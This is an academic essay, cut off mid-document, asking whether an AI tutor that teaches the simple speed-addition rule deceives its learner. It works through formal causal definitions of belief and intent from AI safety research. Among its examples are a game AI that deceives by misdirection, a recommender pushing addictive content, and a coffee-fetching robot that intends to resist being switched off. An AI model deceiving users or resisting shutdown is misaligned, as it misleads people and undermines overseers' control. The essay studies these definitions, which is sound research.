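# Intended and Foreseen False Beliefs in Definitions of AI Deception

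## A false rule taught for the sake of understanding

Most philosophers use "deceive" to mean intentionally causing someone to believe something false. AI safety researchers have formalized this idea so that they can check whether an AI system deceives people and train it not to. Teaching is an awkward case for these definitions because good teachers often tell beginners things that are not strictly true. A *simplifying explanation* is a statement that the speaker knows to be literally false or incomplete, but makes to help the listener understand or do something. If it leaves the listener with a false belief, it is not obvious whether the speaker has deceived them.

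Suppose an AI tutor teaches a beginner how to combine speeds. The tutor's rule is that speeds add. If a passenger walks at 3 miles per hour towards the front of a train that travels at 60, common sense puts the passenger's speed over the ground at 63, an example that Fowler, in *Adding Velocities*, uses to introduce the subject to physics students. For speeds u and v in the same direction, the simple rule gives u + v. The exact rule, which comes from the special theory of relativity, gives

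(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. The tutor knows the exact rule and keeps it back. It wants only that the learner understand.

For trains, the simple and exact rules give almost the same answer. If two trains approach each other at 50 metres per second each, the simple rule says a passenger on one sees the other approach at 100. The exact answer is lower by only about 3 trillionths of a metre per second, because uv/c² is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If two bodies approach each other at half the speed of light each, the simple rule gives c and the exact rule gives 0.8c. Fowler sets a similar exercise about a spaceship whose rockets each add half the speed of light. After the third rocket, the simple rule gives 1.5c and the exact rule gives about 0.93c. A learner who applied the simple rule to spaceships would conclude that a ship can travel faster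 than light, which is impossible.

Real teachers do this too. In *Relativity*, his book for general readers, Einstein derives the simple rule for adding speeds from the example of a man walking along a railway carriage. Unlike the tutor in the speed lesson, he warns that the law "does not hold in reality", but he then assumes it for the time being.

Whether a definition classes the tutor as deceptive matters for both law and AI training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Yet in an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, Starace and colleagues found that 39 per cent gave no formal definition of deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward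 and Åslund, 2023) discusses a training method that prevents deception by removing an AI agent's incentive to influence a human, which also stops the agent from teaching the human.

### The usual definition of deceiving

One dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) that this is far too broad. Under this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would be a deceiver. Steffi would also be a deceiver if she told Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul took her to mean C. S. Lewis. Under the traditional definition, to deceive is therefore to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

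The philosopher Thomas Carson loosens the last condition, requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. If Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he deceives her on Carson's version but not on the stricter one. Sahbane and colleagues adopt the looser wording for AI systems. The choice makes no difference for the tutor, since it believes the simple rule is false. The working definition is therefore that a speaker deceives a listener by intentionally causing the listener to have a false belief that the speaker does not hold.

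Deceiving in this sense differs from lying. It requires the listener to end up with a false belief, while a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. It also doesn't require a false statement. Someone who packs a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty can deceive the thief without saying anything, and Starace and colleagues report on an AI-driven game character that deceived almost entirely by misdirection, using true statements and selective framing. A claim that the tutor deceives therefore has to rest on what the learner comes to believe, not on the literal falsehood of the tutor's sentence. On Mahon's view, the tutor's silence about the exact rule is not enough either, because keeping a person ignorant of a truth is different from giving that person a false belief. Some philosophers disagree and count preventing a true belief as a kind of deception.

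The tutor's good motive does not by itself show that the lesson isn't deceptive. A man who tells his wife that a dress he finds ugly looks good on her is telling a white lie, which is intentional deception even when it is kind. Whether a deception is wrong is a separate, moral question. If the tutor is not deceiving the student, the lesson must fail to meet one of the conditions in the definition.

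### Why AI researchers wanted a test on behaviour

Two of those conditions concern what the deceiver intends and believes. One can usually ask a human teacher about both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers and AI researchers disagree sharply over whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions in the sense the traditional definition requires.

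One solution is to drop the requirement of intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does this. Its definition depends on whether a system's signals lead the receiver to form incorrect beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. But a definition based only on outputs would cover too much. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a machine that flips two coins. The first determines whether the machine announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result is a trade with no admission. This looks like deceit, though nothing in the machine selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit still requires an intent to mislead.

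Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, also keep intent, but define it so that an observer can test for it. They note that other researchers have avoided the word. One group describes a system that acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, without making clear what that means. Another defines lying for language models without mentioning intent, because nobody has clearly defined intention for such models. Ward and colleagues instead propose changing the agent's circumstances and observing whether its behaviour changes. Shkolnikov's machine would show no intent to mislead under such a test, since the coins land the same way whatever the user already believes. Researchers treat belief similarly, by asking how an agent would act if it observed a statement to be true or to be false.

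This aim is more modest than finding out what goes on inside a mind. It also makes the tutor a good test case, because the lesson provides plenty of behaviour to examine from both the tutor and the learner.

### Goal, means and side effect

Each effect an agent causes falls into one of a few categories, and an example from Ward and colleagues shows most of them. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. The donation also puts her on the mailing list for the charity's newsletter.

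Helping people is one of Alice's *goals*, something she wants for its own sake. The charity receiving the money is a *means*, something she brings about because it serves her goal. The newsletter is a *side effect*. Her donation causes it, but it is not part of her reason for donating, and she would have donated without it. A *foreseen* outcome is one the agent expects. If Alice read the form before she signed, she foresaw the newsletter. It is still a side effect, even if she turns out to enjoy reading it, because she did not donate in order to get it.

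Lawyers and philosophers use *direct intent* to mean aiming at an outcome, whether as a goal or as a means. The law sometimes also treats a virtually certain side effect as intended, which is called *oblique intent*. Alice directly intends the help and the arrival of the money, but not the newsletter.

That verdict is harder to defend than common sense suggests. Rozeboom accepts that a fully rational person seems able to foresee an important side effect without intending it, but then sets out two plausible claims about deliberation that together imply the opposite. One is that a rational person who takes an important side effect into account when deciding on an action also decides to bring about that side effect. On this claim, a tutor that noticed the problem with spaceships, weighed it and taught the rule anyway would also have decided to bring about the learner's error, while a tutor that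 never thought about spaceships might not have.

### How to read a causal model

The formal definitions state all this in terms of a *causal model*, a diagram of variables and arrows with rules for how each variable depends on those that point to it. Three kinds of variable appear in it:

- A *decision variable* is a choice that an agent makes. Diagrams show it as a square.
- A *chance variable* is a fact about the world that no agent in the model chooses. Diagrams show it as a circle.
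- A *utility variable* measures how well things turn out for an agent. Diagrams show it as a diamond.

An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision instead shows what the agent observes before it chooses.

Sahbane and colleagues give a small example with two players, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Its type is the chance variable, which only the signaller observes. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 units of utility if the target doesn't attack, and 1 unit for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

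A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its action from what it observes. The signaller's honest policy is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. It could instead always defend. Suppose the target attacks only when it sees a retreat. A weak signaller that retreats is then attacked and ends up with 1, while a weak signaller that defends ends up with 2. Always defending therefore serves the signaller better than the honest policy, and it lets a weak signaller pass for a strong one, which anyone would call deception.

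An *intervention* sets a variable in the model to a chosen value, overriding whatever the arrows into it would have produced. If an intervention fixes the target's decision at "do not attack", a weak signaller gets 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it prefers to retreat. It was evidently defending to prevent the attack, and it has no reason to defend once the intervention rules the attack out. The formal test of intent builds on comparisons of this kind.

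The speed lesson fits the same diagram. The tutor decides which rule to state, the learner hears it and decides how to answer a problem, and the tutor's utility depends on how well the learner understands. The weak signaller benefits from the target's mistake, because a target that knew the truth would attack, whereas the tutor gains nothing from the learner's being wrong about spaceships. But both speakers get what they want through the listener's response to the message, so the arrows alone don't distinguish the tutor from the deceptive signaller.

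### The argument that the tutor deceives

With these notions in hand, the case against the tutor is short.

Premise 1: The rule that speeds add is false.

Premise 2: The learner comes to believe the rule because the tutor states it.

Premise 3: The tutor does not believe the rule.

Premise 4: The tutor intends what it causes by stating the rule.

The tutor intentionally causes the learner to have a false belief that the tutor does not hold, so by the usual definition it deceives the learner.

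Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject a premise or give up the definition, so each premise needs its own test.

Premise 3 is the hardest to deny, because the tutor has the exact rule available and would use it to calculate the speed of a spaceship.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which is too strong as stated. The tutor certainly intends to state the rule and intends the learner to understand something as a result. It does not follow that the tutor intends every belief the statement produces, just as Alice intended the donation but not the newsletter. If "intends" means direct intent, the argument works only if the learner's false belief is the tutor's goal or a means to it. Nobody supposes that it is the goal, but it is much less clear whether it is a means, because the learner seems to gain understanding precisely by accepting the rule.

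The answer may also depend on what else the tutor could have said. In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2023) argues that we always intend an action in contrast to some alternative. A tutor may give the simple rule rather than the exact one because the simple rule is easier to use, and may give it rather than say nothing because it wants the learner to accept some rule. The learner's acceptance of the rule matters more to the second choice than to the first.

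Premises 1 and 2 may not concern the same proposition. "Speeds add, exactly and always" is false even for trains, by those 3 trillionths of a metre per second, but "Speeds add closely enough for trains" is true. A beginner who has only ever thought about trains might believe either one, and might never have considered a case where the difference matters. If the learner believes only the second, the tutor has caused no false belief, and the argument fails regardless of what the tutor intended.

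## Whether the learner ends up with a false belief

The second premise of the argument against the tutor is that the learner comes to believe the false rule. But learners do not always believe the literal content of what a teacher says.

### Lies-to-children

Simplifications of this kind are popularly called "lies-to-children". The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart discussed the idea in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994), and *The Science of Discworld* (1999), which they wrote with the novelist Terry Pratchett, brought it to a much larger audience. *Telling Lies to Children* (Kastens and Chayes, 2011) quotes that book's definition of a lie-to-children as a false statement that "leads the child's mind towards a more accurate explanation", one the child could not have appreciated without it. According to the Discworld & Terry Pratchett Wiki's *Lies-To-Children*, teachers at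 the next stage tell the pupil that the first version was needed "so that now we can tell you why it isn't exactly true".

This definition covers the statement and what it prepares the child for, but doesn't specify whether the child believes the statement or whether the teacher wants the child to. In Langford's *Weird Science*, an interview with Pratchett, Stewart and Cohen, Cohen jokes that a Swedish audience nearly lynched him and Stewart over the phrase because the audience "didn't understand the metaphor". Pratchett says in the same interview that most people need only "enough" science, and that the metaphors and analogies used to provide it cause trouble when people mistake them for the truth. So he thought some people take them literally, and presumably that others don't.

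Teachers have also disputed the word "lie". One scientist who replied to Kastens and Chayes objected that approximations are attempts to understand, not attempts to deceive. A follow-up post, SERC's *But should we call them "lies"?*, notes that dictionary definitions differ. If a lie is any intentionally false statement, the phrase is accurate whenever the teacher knows the statement is false, but it is on "shaky ground" if a lie also requires an intent to deceive.

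Cohen and Stewart also suggested that any description simple enough for a human mind is a lie-to-children. By that definition, everyone who explains anything would be doing what the tutor does. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, avoids this by counting only cases where the speaker could readily give a more accurate account but chooses the less accurate one. The speed lesson is such a case, since the exact rule is one line of algebra.

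### "Near enough"

People often say things they don't mean strictly, and listeners make allowances. Someone who says it is three o'clock when it is two minutes past misleads nobody. An earth science teacher who replied to Kastens and Chayes gives an example from geology. Geologists say there is "time missing" where one layer of rock rests on a much older one. They mean that the rock that would have recorded that time is missing, and other geologists understand this.

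The speed lesson may be loose talk of the same kind. The tutor says that speeds add, the learner understands this to mean that they add approximately, and so the learner's belief is true.

Whether this works depends on what the learner can be expected to know. Lepoutre calls a falsehood *transparent* if the speaker uses it in a way, or in a setting, that makes its falsity plain. He thinks many classroom falsehoods are transparent. Some teachers announce that Newton's mechanics has been superseded before they teach it. Others reveal this later, when they explain why a new theory is needed. After a few such revelations, pupils may expect that what they learn at school is not strictly true. Einstein's warning to his readers makes his version of the speed lesson transparent. Even without a warning, a pupil who has already had to give up one model of the atom might be somewhat suspicious of the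 tutor's rule.

But specialists and beginners can hear the same sentence differently, a point Lepoutre takes from the philosopher Corey Dethier. Scientists know that their colleagues simplify, so they recognize a simplification when they hear one, while people outside the field may not. Lepoutre expects the public to know that the "greenhouse effect" is a metaphor, but the earth science teacher reports that he greatly disturbed a biologist at his own university by telling her that the atmosphere does not act like a greenhouse. This is only one anecdote, but if a working scientist can take a neighbouring field's metaphor literally, a beginner can certainly take a rule literally when it comes with no warning.

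"Speeds always add, near enough" is also false. For two bodies that each move at half the speed of light, the simple rule gives an answer a quarter too high, which is not near enough for any ordinary purpose. The learner's belief is true only if the learner limits the rule to slow-moving things, and the tutor has not mentioned a limit.

### Using the rule without believing it

A different defence is that the learner uses the rule without believing it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls an inaccurate statement that is useful for understanding a "felicitous falsehood". In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) denies that anyone should believe such statements and says that people should *accept* them instead. To accept a statement, in her sense, is to be willing and able to use it in reasoning or action when trying to learn or understand something.

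Her standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. Chemists know that no real gas obeys the law exactly, but they use it where the difference doesn't matter. Similarly, a learner might use the tutor's rule to work out a passenger's speed without having an opinion on whether the rule is exact.

But Elgin's chemists know what kind of statement they are using. She says that people should be aware of this, and that accepting a statement as true is different from accepting it as a felicitous falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* similarly says that a scientist who takes the ideal gas law for a fact has an understanding of gases that is defective in some way. The tutor's learner is closer to this scientist than to the chemists, because nobody has told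 the learner that the rule is a simplification. A learner who accepts the rule probably accepts it as true.

It is also hard to say how accepting a rule as true differs from believing it, and formal work on deception mostly doesn't draw this distinction. Starace and colleagues describe the belief that matters for deception as a kind of acceptance, in which the agent acts as though a proposition is true, whatever is going on in its mind. Elgin's notion of acceptance doesn't quite match this. A physicist who adds speeds for trains but switches to the exact rule for spaceships accepts the simple rule in Elgin's sense, without acting as though it were exactly true. A learner who calls the rule "only a tool" but still uses it for a spaceship is acting as though it were exactly true. So saying that the learner merely accepts the rule helps the tutor only if there is some point at which the learner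 would stop using it.

### Believing a hedged version

The learner may instead believe something more careful than what the tutor said. For example, the philosopher Tamer Nawar proposes that people who seem to rely on the gas law PV = nRT really believe "approximately, PV = nRT" or "as an idealization, PV = nRT", both of which may be true.

Elgin replies that these statements may deserve belief, but that they cannot generally replace the original in calculations. In the speed lesson, for example, a learner who is told that "as an idealization, speeds add", and who knows that the train moves at 60 and the passenger walks at 3, can't conclude anything about how fast the passenger is actually moving. From "speeds add approximately", the learner can conclude that the passenger is moving at about 63. Elgin allows that an approximate version is sometimes a suitable replacement, and this one is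 accurate enough for trains.

Elgin holds that every statement is either true or false, so one that is only approximately true is strictly false. The tutor's own, unhedged rule therefore doesn't count as true just because it is close to the truth.

There is no evidence that the learner has the hedged version in mind. The learner could have worked out the limit independently, or assumed that a rule taught with trains applies only to trains. But a beginner who has never thought about anything faster than an aeroplane may not have put any limit on the rule. One way to find out is to set the learner a problem with speeds too high for the rule to hold.

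### The response test for belief

The definitions built on causal models test belief in much this way. Sahbane and colleagues take their version from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent believes a proposition φ if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

The proposition has to be about the values of variables in the model. In the game between the signaller and the target, let φ be "the signaller is strong". Suppose the signaller is weak but defends anyway, and the target holds back. The target would also have held back if it had seen that the signaller was strong, so it meets the first condition. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it meets the second. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

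To apply the test to the speed lesson, we need a variable in the model for which rule is correct, the simple one or the exact one. Laws of nature don't vary, but the test only requires that the learner could respond differently to learning that one rule or the other is correct. Let φ be "the simple rule is exactly right". Observing that φ is false means seeing the exact rule and being able to calculate with it. The results depend on the question and the learner.

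| Question and learner | Answer after the lesson | Answer on observing that φ is true | Answer on observing that φ is false | Belief about φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger on a train, any beginner who can add | 63 mph | 63 mph | 63 mph | Cannot be identified |
| Two bodies at half the speed of light, learner who applies the rule | c | c | 0.8c | Believes φ, falsely |
| Same bodies, learner who doubts that the rule applies | "I don't know" | c | 0.8c | No belief either way |
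| Same bodies, learner who has read ahead | 0.8c | c | 0.8c | Believes that φ is false |

On the train question, the learner gives the same answer whether or not the rule is exact, so the second condition fails. Starace and colleagues describe belief in such a case as unidentifiable from behaviour. The learner may still be firmly convinced that the rule is exact, but the answer to this question can't show it.

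On the other question, a learner who applies the simple rule answers c, as they would if they had observed that the simple rule was exact. If they had seen the exact rule, they would have answered 0.8c. Both conditions hold, and the belief is false. The result would be the same if the learner had discovered only that the simple rule was inexact, because they would then presumably have declined to answer instead of answering c.

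The learner who says "I don't know" does not meet the first condition. Such a learner may have understood the rule as loose talk, accepted it as a tool or believed a hedged version of it. The test does not distinguish between these, but the tutor doesn't need it to, because none of them involves a false belief about the fast-moving bodies. A learner who gives any of these explanations but still answers c has a false belief by this test.

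### Which decision to put in the model

The same learner, one minute after the lesson, can therefore have no identifiable belief under a model that contains only the train question and a false belief under a model that contains the other question. The difference depends only on which decision the modeler chose to include.

This seems odd, since we don't normally think that what people believe depends on what someone asks them. One could fix this by saying that the learner believes the rule is exact if some possible question would bring the belief out, but then almost every rule of thumb would leave its users with a false belief. If asked "Is this rule exactly right?", a learner who says "yes", and would have said "no" after observing that it was inexact, would count as believing the rule is exact, even if that learner has only ever thought about trains. A question about trains would also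 bring the belief out if it demanded enough decimal places.

The alternative is to include only the decisions that the learner is likely to face. If the course ends with trains, the second premise of the argument against the tutor has no support. If the next chapter has exercises about spaceships, the premise is true of any learner who would apply the rule to them. This narrower choice makes the verdict depend on a forecast of the learner's future, and it leaves out beliefs that a person sincerely holds but never has a chance to use. It still seems better for judging a tutor, because it picks out the errors that will affect what the learner does.

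The question may also create the belief. A beginner who has never thought about half the speed of light has to decide on the spot whether the rule extends that far. If the beginner answers c, the test cannot show whether they already held the false belief or formed it when asked. This may not matter much for the second premise, because the tutor's rule led to the answer in either case.

### Whether understanding needs truth

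The tutor wants only for the learner to understand. If understanding a subject requires having no false beliefs about it, a learner who believes that speeds add exactly does not have what the tutor wanted. Nobody can know that speeds add exactly, because they don't, and knowledge requires truth. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding a subject does too.

Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that a theory of understanding that insists on truth can't do justice to science, because science relies on models and idealizations that are strictly false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two of her cases. A seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, although biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Copernicus believed that the Earth orbits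 the sun in a circle rather than an ellipse, yet he understood planetary motion better than earlier astronomers did. In both cases the false belief is central to the person's view of the subject.

Linda Zagzebski goes further and suggests that the truth can hinder understanding. People usually learn a single figure for how fast objects fall towards the Earth in a vacuum. The figure is slightly wrong because it ignores the gravity of everything except the Earth, but Zagzebski thinks that for most purposes believing it gives people more understanding than the far more complicated truth would.

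Jonathan Kvanvig defends a stricter view. Someone who understands a subject may have false beliefs about its details, but their central beliefs about it must be true. By this standard, the seven-year-old does not yet understand human evolution, even if she is much better off than a child who thinks humans didn't evolve at all.

Several reasons favour requiring some truth for understanding. A student who gets a bad grade may say "I thought I understood this subject, but I don't", which would make little sense if understanding only required beliefs that fit together. Without a truth requirement, a person with a consistent delusion could count as understanding the events it concerns. Carter and Gordon add that it would be hard to explain why people treat the facts as relevant to whether someone understands. These are serious objections to the view that none of one's beliefs need be true. They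 are much weaker against Elgin's view, since she also requires sensitivity to the facts and thinks only that the requirement should not be "slavish".

Duncan Pritchard offers a way to accept Elgin's examples from science while still holding that understanding requires truth. Scientists who use an idealization needn't believe it, so their understanding needn't contain any false beliefs. This is plausible for the chemist using the gas law, but less so for the seven-year-old, who presumably simply believes that humans came from apes, or for a beginner who has heard one rule about speeds without any qualifications.

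For Elgin, then, the tutor can achieve its goal with a learner who believes the rule is exact. That learner can predict how fast the passenger moves and see why walking forwards on a train increases the speed, which is some understanding of motion. But the learner could understand this much by accepting the rule without believing it is exact.

On Kvanvig's view, whether the learner can hold the false belief and still understand depends on what the tutor wants the learner to understand. If the subject is the motion of trains, the exactness of the rule is a detail, and the learner can be wrong about it and still understand. If the subject is how speeds combine in general, the rule is central. A learner who believes it without restriction doesn't yet understand, and the tutor hasn't achieved its aim. The false belief could at most be a stage on the way to understanding, as it is in *The Science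 of Discworld*.

### Teaching false science

Philosophers of education have separately asked whether teachers should knowingly teach falsehoods. In *How to Justify Teaching False Science* (2008), Slater notes that science teachers often do, which conflicts with the value of teaching only what is true. He argues that this conflict can be only partly dissolved. He proposes that science lessons aim to help pupils understand how science works and what sorts of facts it tries to provide, rather than to stock them with facts about the world. He concludes that even secondary schools should teach more of the history and philosophy of science.

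If the speed lesson followed Slater's plan, it might explain how physicists came to replace the simple rule. A learner who knew that history would have a reason to hesitate over the half-light-speed question. As the lesson stands, though, the tutor is teaching the kind of fact that Slater wants to make less important.

Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, discuss distortions in the teaching of philosophy. Their example is the division of early modern philosophers into rationalists and empiricists, which still organizes most undergraduate courses on the period although it doesn't match the history. They call a distortion a *caricature* if it improves, or at least doesn't harm, students' understanding of the past, and a *myth* if it undermines that understanding, even if it has other benefits, such as helping students learn philosophical methods. They think that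 caricatures can be acceptable and that myth-making is unjustified.

If the distinction carries over to physics, the simple rule is a caricature for learners who apply it only to trains, but closer to a myth for those who also apply it to spaceships. It leaves the second group with a worse grasp of fast motion than if they had known that they didn't understand it, and the benefits for their arithmetic would not excuse that.

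Kastens and Chayes distinguish simplifications that a later teacher has to correct from those a later teacher can add to. Chayes, who was fifteen when they wrote, remembered a second-grade teacher who told the class that you can't subtract a large number from a smaller one, which a later teacher has to undo. They think it is much less harmful to tell young children that the moon causes the tides and leave out the sun, because the next teacher can say "there's more to it than that" instead of "that's not quite right". The speed rule could be either kind of simplification. Because the two rules nearly agree for trains, a physics teacher can present the exact one as an extension of what the learner already knows. But a learner who believed that speeds add without limit has to unlearn that belief. In a later comment on the post, Kastens supports including some inaccurate "stepping-stone ideas"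 in school curricula, provided that the curriculum explains why they are useful.

Lepoutre accepts that the simplification has a drawback even when it works. In the 1980s, scientists found that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned severely. NASA's satellite picture grouped the measurements into a few colours, which made the thin region look like a hole with a sharp edge. The image and the word "hole" helped the public grasp a real danger, and could do so whether or not people realized there was no literal hole. Someone who believed in a literal hole still had a false belief, which Lepoutre counts as a drawback to weigh against the benefit.

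He judges the harm of such mistakes partly by how much a belief explains. The thinning of the ozone layer explains the greater risk of skin cancer, while the difference between a very thin layer and a hole explains comparatively little. Similarly, the difference between the simple and exact rules explains nothing that a passenger will notice about a train. But for a learner who goes on to study light, that difference explains why no rocket can pass the speed of light by adding one boost to another, so a mistake about it does much more harm.

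## A causal test of what the tutor intends

If the learner does end up believing that speeds add without limit, the argument against the tutor depends on its fourth premise, that the tutor intends what it causes. Ward and colleagues test intent by comparing what an agent did with something else it could have done. The agent intended to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

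For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to burn the garage down, so he intends to get the payment. If something else were going to wreck the car anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so the loss of the car is a foreseen side effect. The law may still treat that loss as obliquely intended, but this test covers only direct intent.

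Starace and colleagues apply the test by asking whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to occur regardless. They ask this about an algorithm's design, and count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm is structured as it is. A tutor would meet this description if its developers made it give simple rules because learners who believe such rules do better.

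### Fixing several outcomes at once

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an earlier version of the test. Its agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each possible outcome. It chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

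The simple test can miss intended outcomes because it guarantees only one outcome at a time. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Leaving aside the risk of jail, he gets 50 units of utility if Rufus dies and 50 if Sibella dies. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would get 50 by doing nothing and 100 by planting the bomb, so he would still plant it. He would also plant it if Sibella were certain to die. By the simple test, he therefore intended neither death, although he planted the bomb to kill them both.

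The 2018 definition solves this by fixing several outcomes together. An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing an action if there is a set of variables Y, containing O, that meets two conditions:

1. If every variable in Y took the value it would have had under the action, some alternative would have at least as high an expected utility as the action.
2. No smaller set within Y meets the first condition.

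For Louis, Y contains both deaths. The second condition, *minimality*, excludes side effects. If Louis cared only about Rufus's death, guaranteeing it would be enough to make him leave the bomb at home, so a set that also contained Sibella's death would be larger than necessary.

Whoever applies the test has to choose the *reference set*, the alternatives to compare with the action. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can take either of two jobs that each pay $1,000. The money is worth 5 to him and the work is worth −1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first job, for a total of 7.

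If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Not working would be worth only 5 if the money were guaranteed and 3 if his girlfriend were impressed anyway, but it would be worth 8 if both were 
true. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way. The choice of alternative can matter for the tutor too, as Peet's view of intention suggested.

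### The sleeping user

Someone can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. A doctor who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the intended value be a possible result of the action, and that no other possible result have a higher expected utility.

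Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, calls this last requirement "quite extreme", since an agent may be satisfied with a result that is merely good enough. Ward and colleagues show that it can also identify the wrong outcome as intended. They imagine an algorithm that recommends comedies, dramas or addictive content and gets utility when the user watches. It recommends addictive content, which the user always watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even more utility. Since this is the best possible outcome, the 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. The definition therefore counts the user's falling asleep as intended, though the algorithm can't influence it, and leaves out the reason the algorithm chose addictive content.

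Ashton also finds it problematic that the 2018 definition can require utilities for situations that make no intuitive sense. In his example, a plane's owner bombs it for the insurance. The payout is worth 100, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth some negative number k, so bombing the plane is worth 100 + k. Going shopping with the payout guaranteed would be worth 101, which is more than bombing the plane, so the owner intended to get the payout. Going shopping with only the deaths guaranteed would be worth 1 + k, which is less, so the owner did not directly intend the deaths. The first comparison requires a utility for an insurer paying out on a plane that never exploded.

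### The 2024 definition

Ward and colleagues remove the requirement that the outcome be the best one and instead identify the circumstances in which the agent intended it. A *setting* in their model specifies everything that chance decides. Together, the setting and the agent's policy determine the value of every variable. A *reference policy* is an alternative to compare with the agent's actual policy.

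An agent following a policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in a setting e if:

1. There is a set of variables Y that contains O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings w. The setting e is in w for every variable in O.
2. There is a reference policy π̂ that would be at least as good as π if each variable in Y took, in the settings in its w, the value it would have had under π.
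3. No proper subsets of Y and the sets w satisfy condition 2.

Condition 2 can also be written as an inequality:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed as under π in the settings w

The first condition allows for agents that, like Louis, act for several reasons. The second is the comparison from the garage fire. The third removes any outcome or setting that the comparison doesn't need.

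Ward and colleagues show why settings matter with the example of a spy who sends signals to enemy submarines to lead them into minefields, which may be to the east or west. When the mines are to the east, the spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy didn't intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. Similarly, guaranteeing that the sleeping user "watches" changes nothing, so no minimal set of settings includes the ones where the user is asleep. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world.

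The definition also covers means. In another example, a robot that has to fetch coffee must get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so it intends all of them, including resisting being switched off. The law treats means in the same way. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a man who bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. Similarly, if the tutor uses the learner's false belief as a means to understanding, it intends that belief even though its aim is good.

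### What the diagram can rule out

The arrows in a causal model are sometimes enough to show that an agent did not intend an outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the model has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to that outcome and on to the agent's utility.

The proof relies on minimality. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same under both policies, so fixing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to the agent's utility, fixing it doesn't affect how well the agent does. In both cases, the comparison is the same without fixing that outcome, so a set that contains it isn't minimal. Bob's fire has an arrow to Alice's car, but the car has no arrow to Bob's utility, so he can't have intended to destroy it.

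Such a path is necessary for intent but doesn't prove it. For any diagram with such a path, Ward and colleagues can choose rules for the variables that make the outcome intended, by letting the agent's utility depend entirely on the outcome and the outcome entirely on the decision. Other rules for the same diagram may give a different result.

In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) object to putting agents into the diagram. They argue that this makes the agent one more mechanism, so the model no longer distinguishes how the world works on its own from how it works when someone interferes. They also argue that it creates a loop, because effects point back to the actions that caused them. The second objection doesn't seem to apply to Ward and colleagues, who don't allow loops in their diagrams.

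Compagno and Zennaro instead pair a model of what happened with a model of what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. Their example is a smoker who would quit if smoking brought no pleasure, but would continue if it left no tar in the lungs. The smoker therefore intends the pleasure and not the tar. Their formal framework is different, but it also identifies intended effects by how the agent's choice depends on them.

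### One hundred learners

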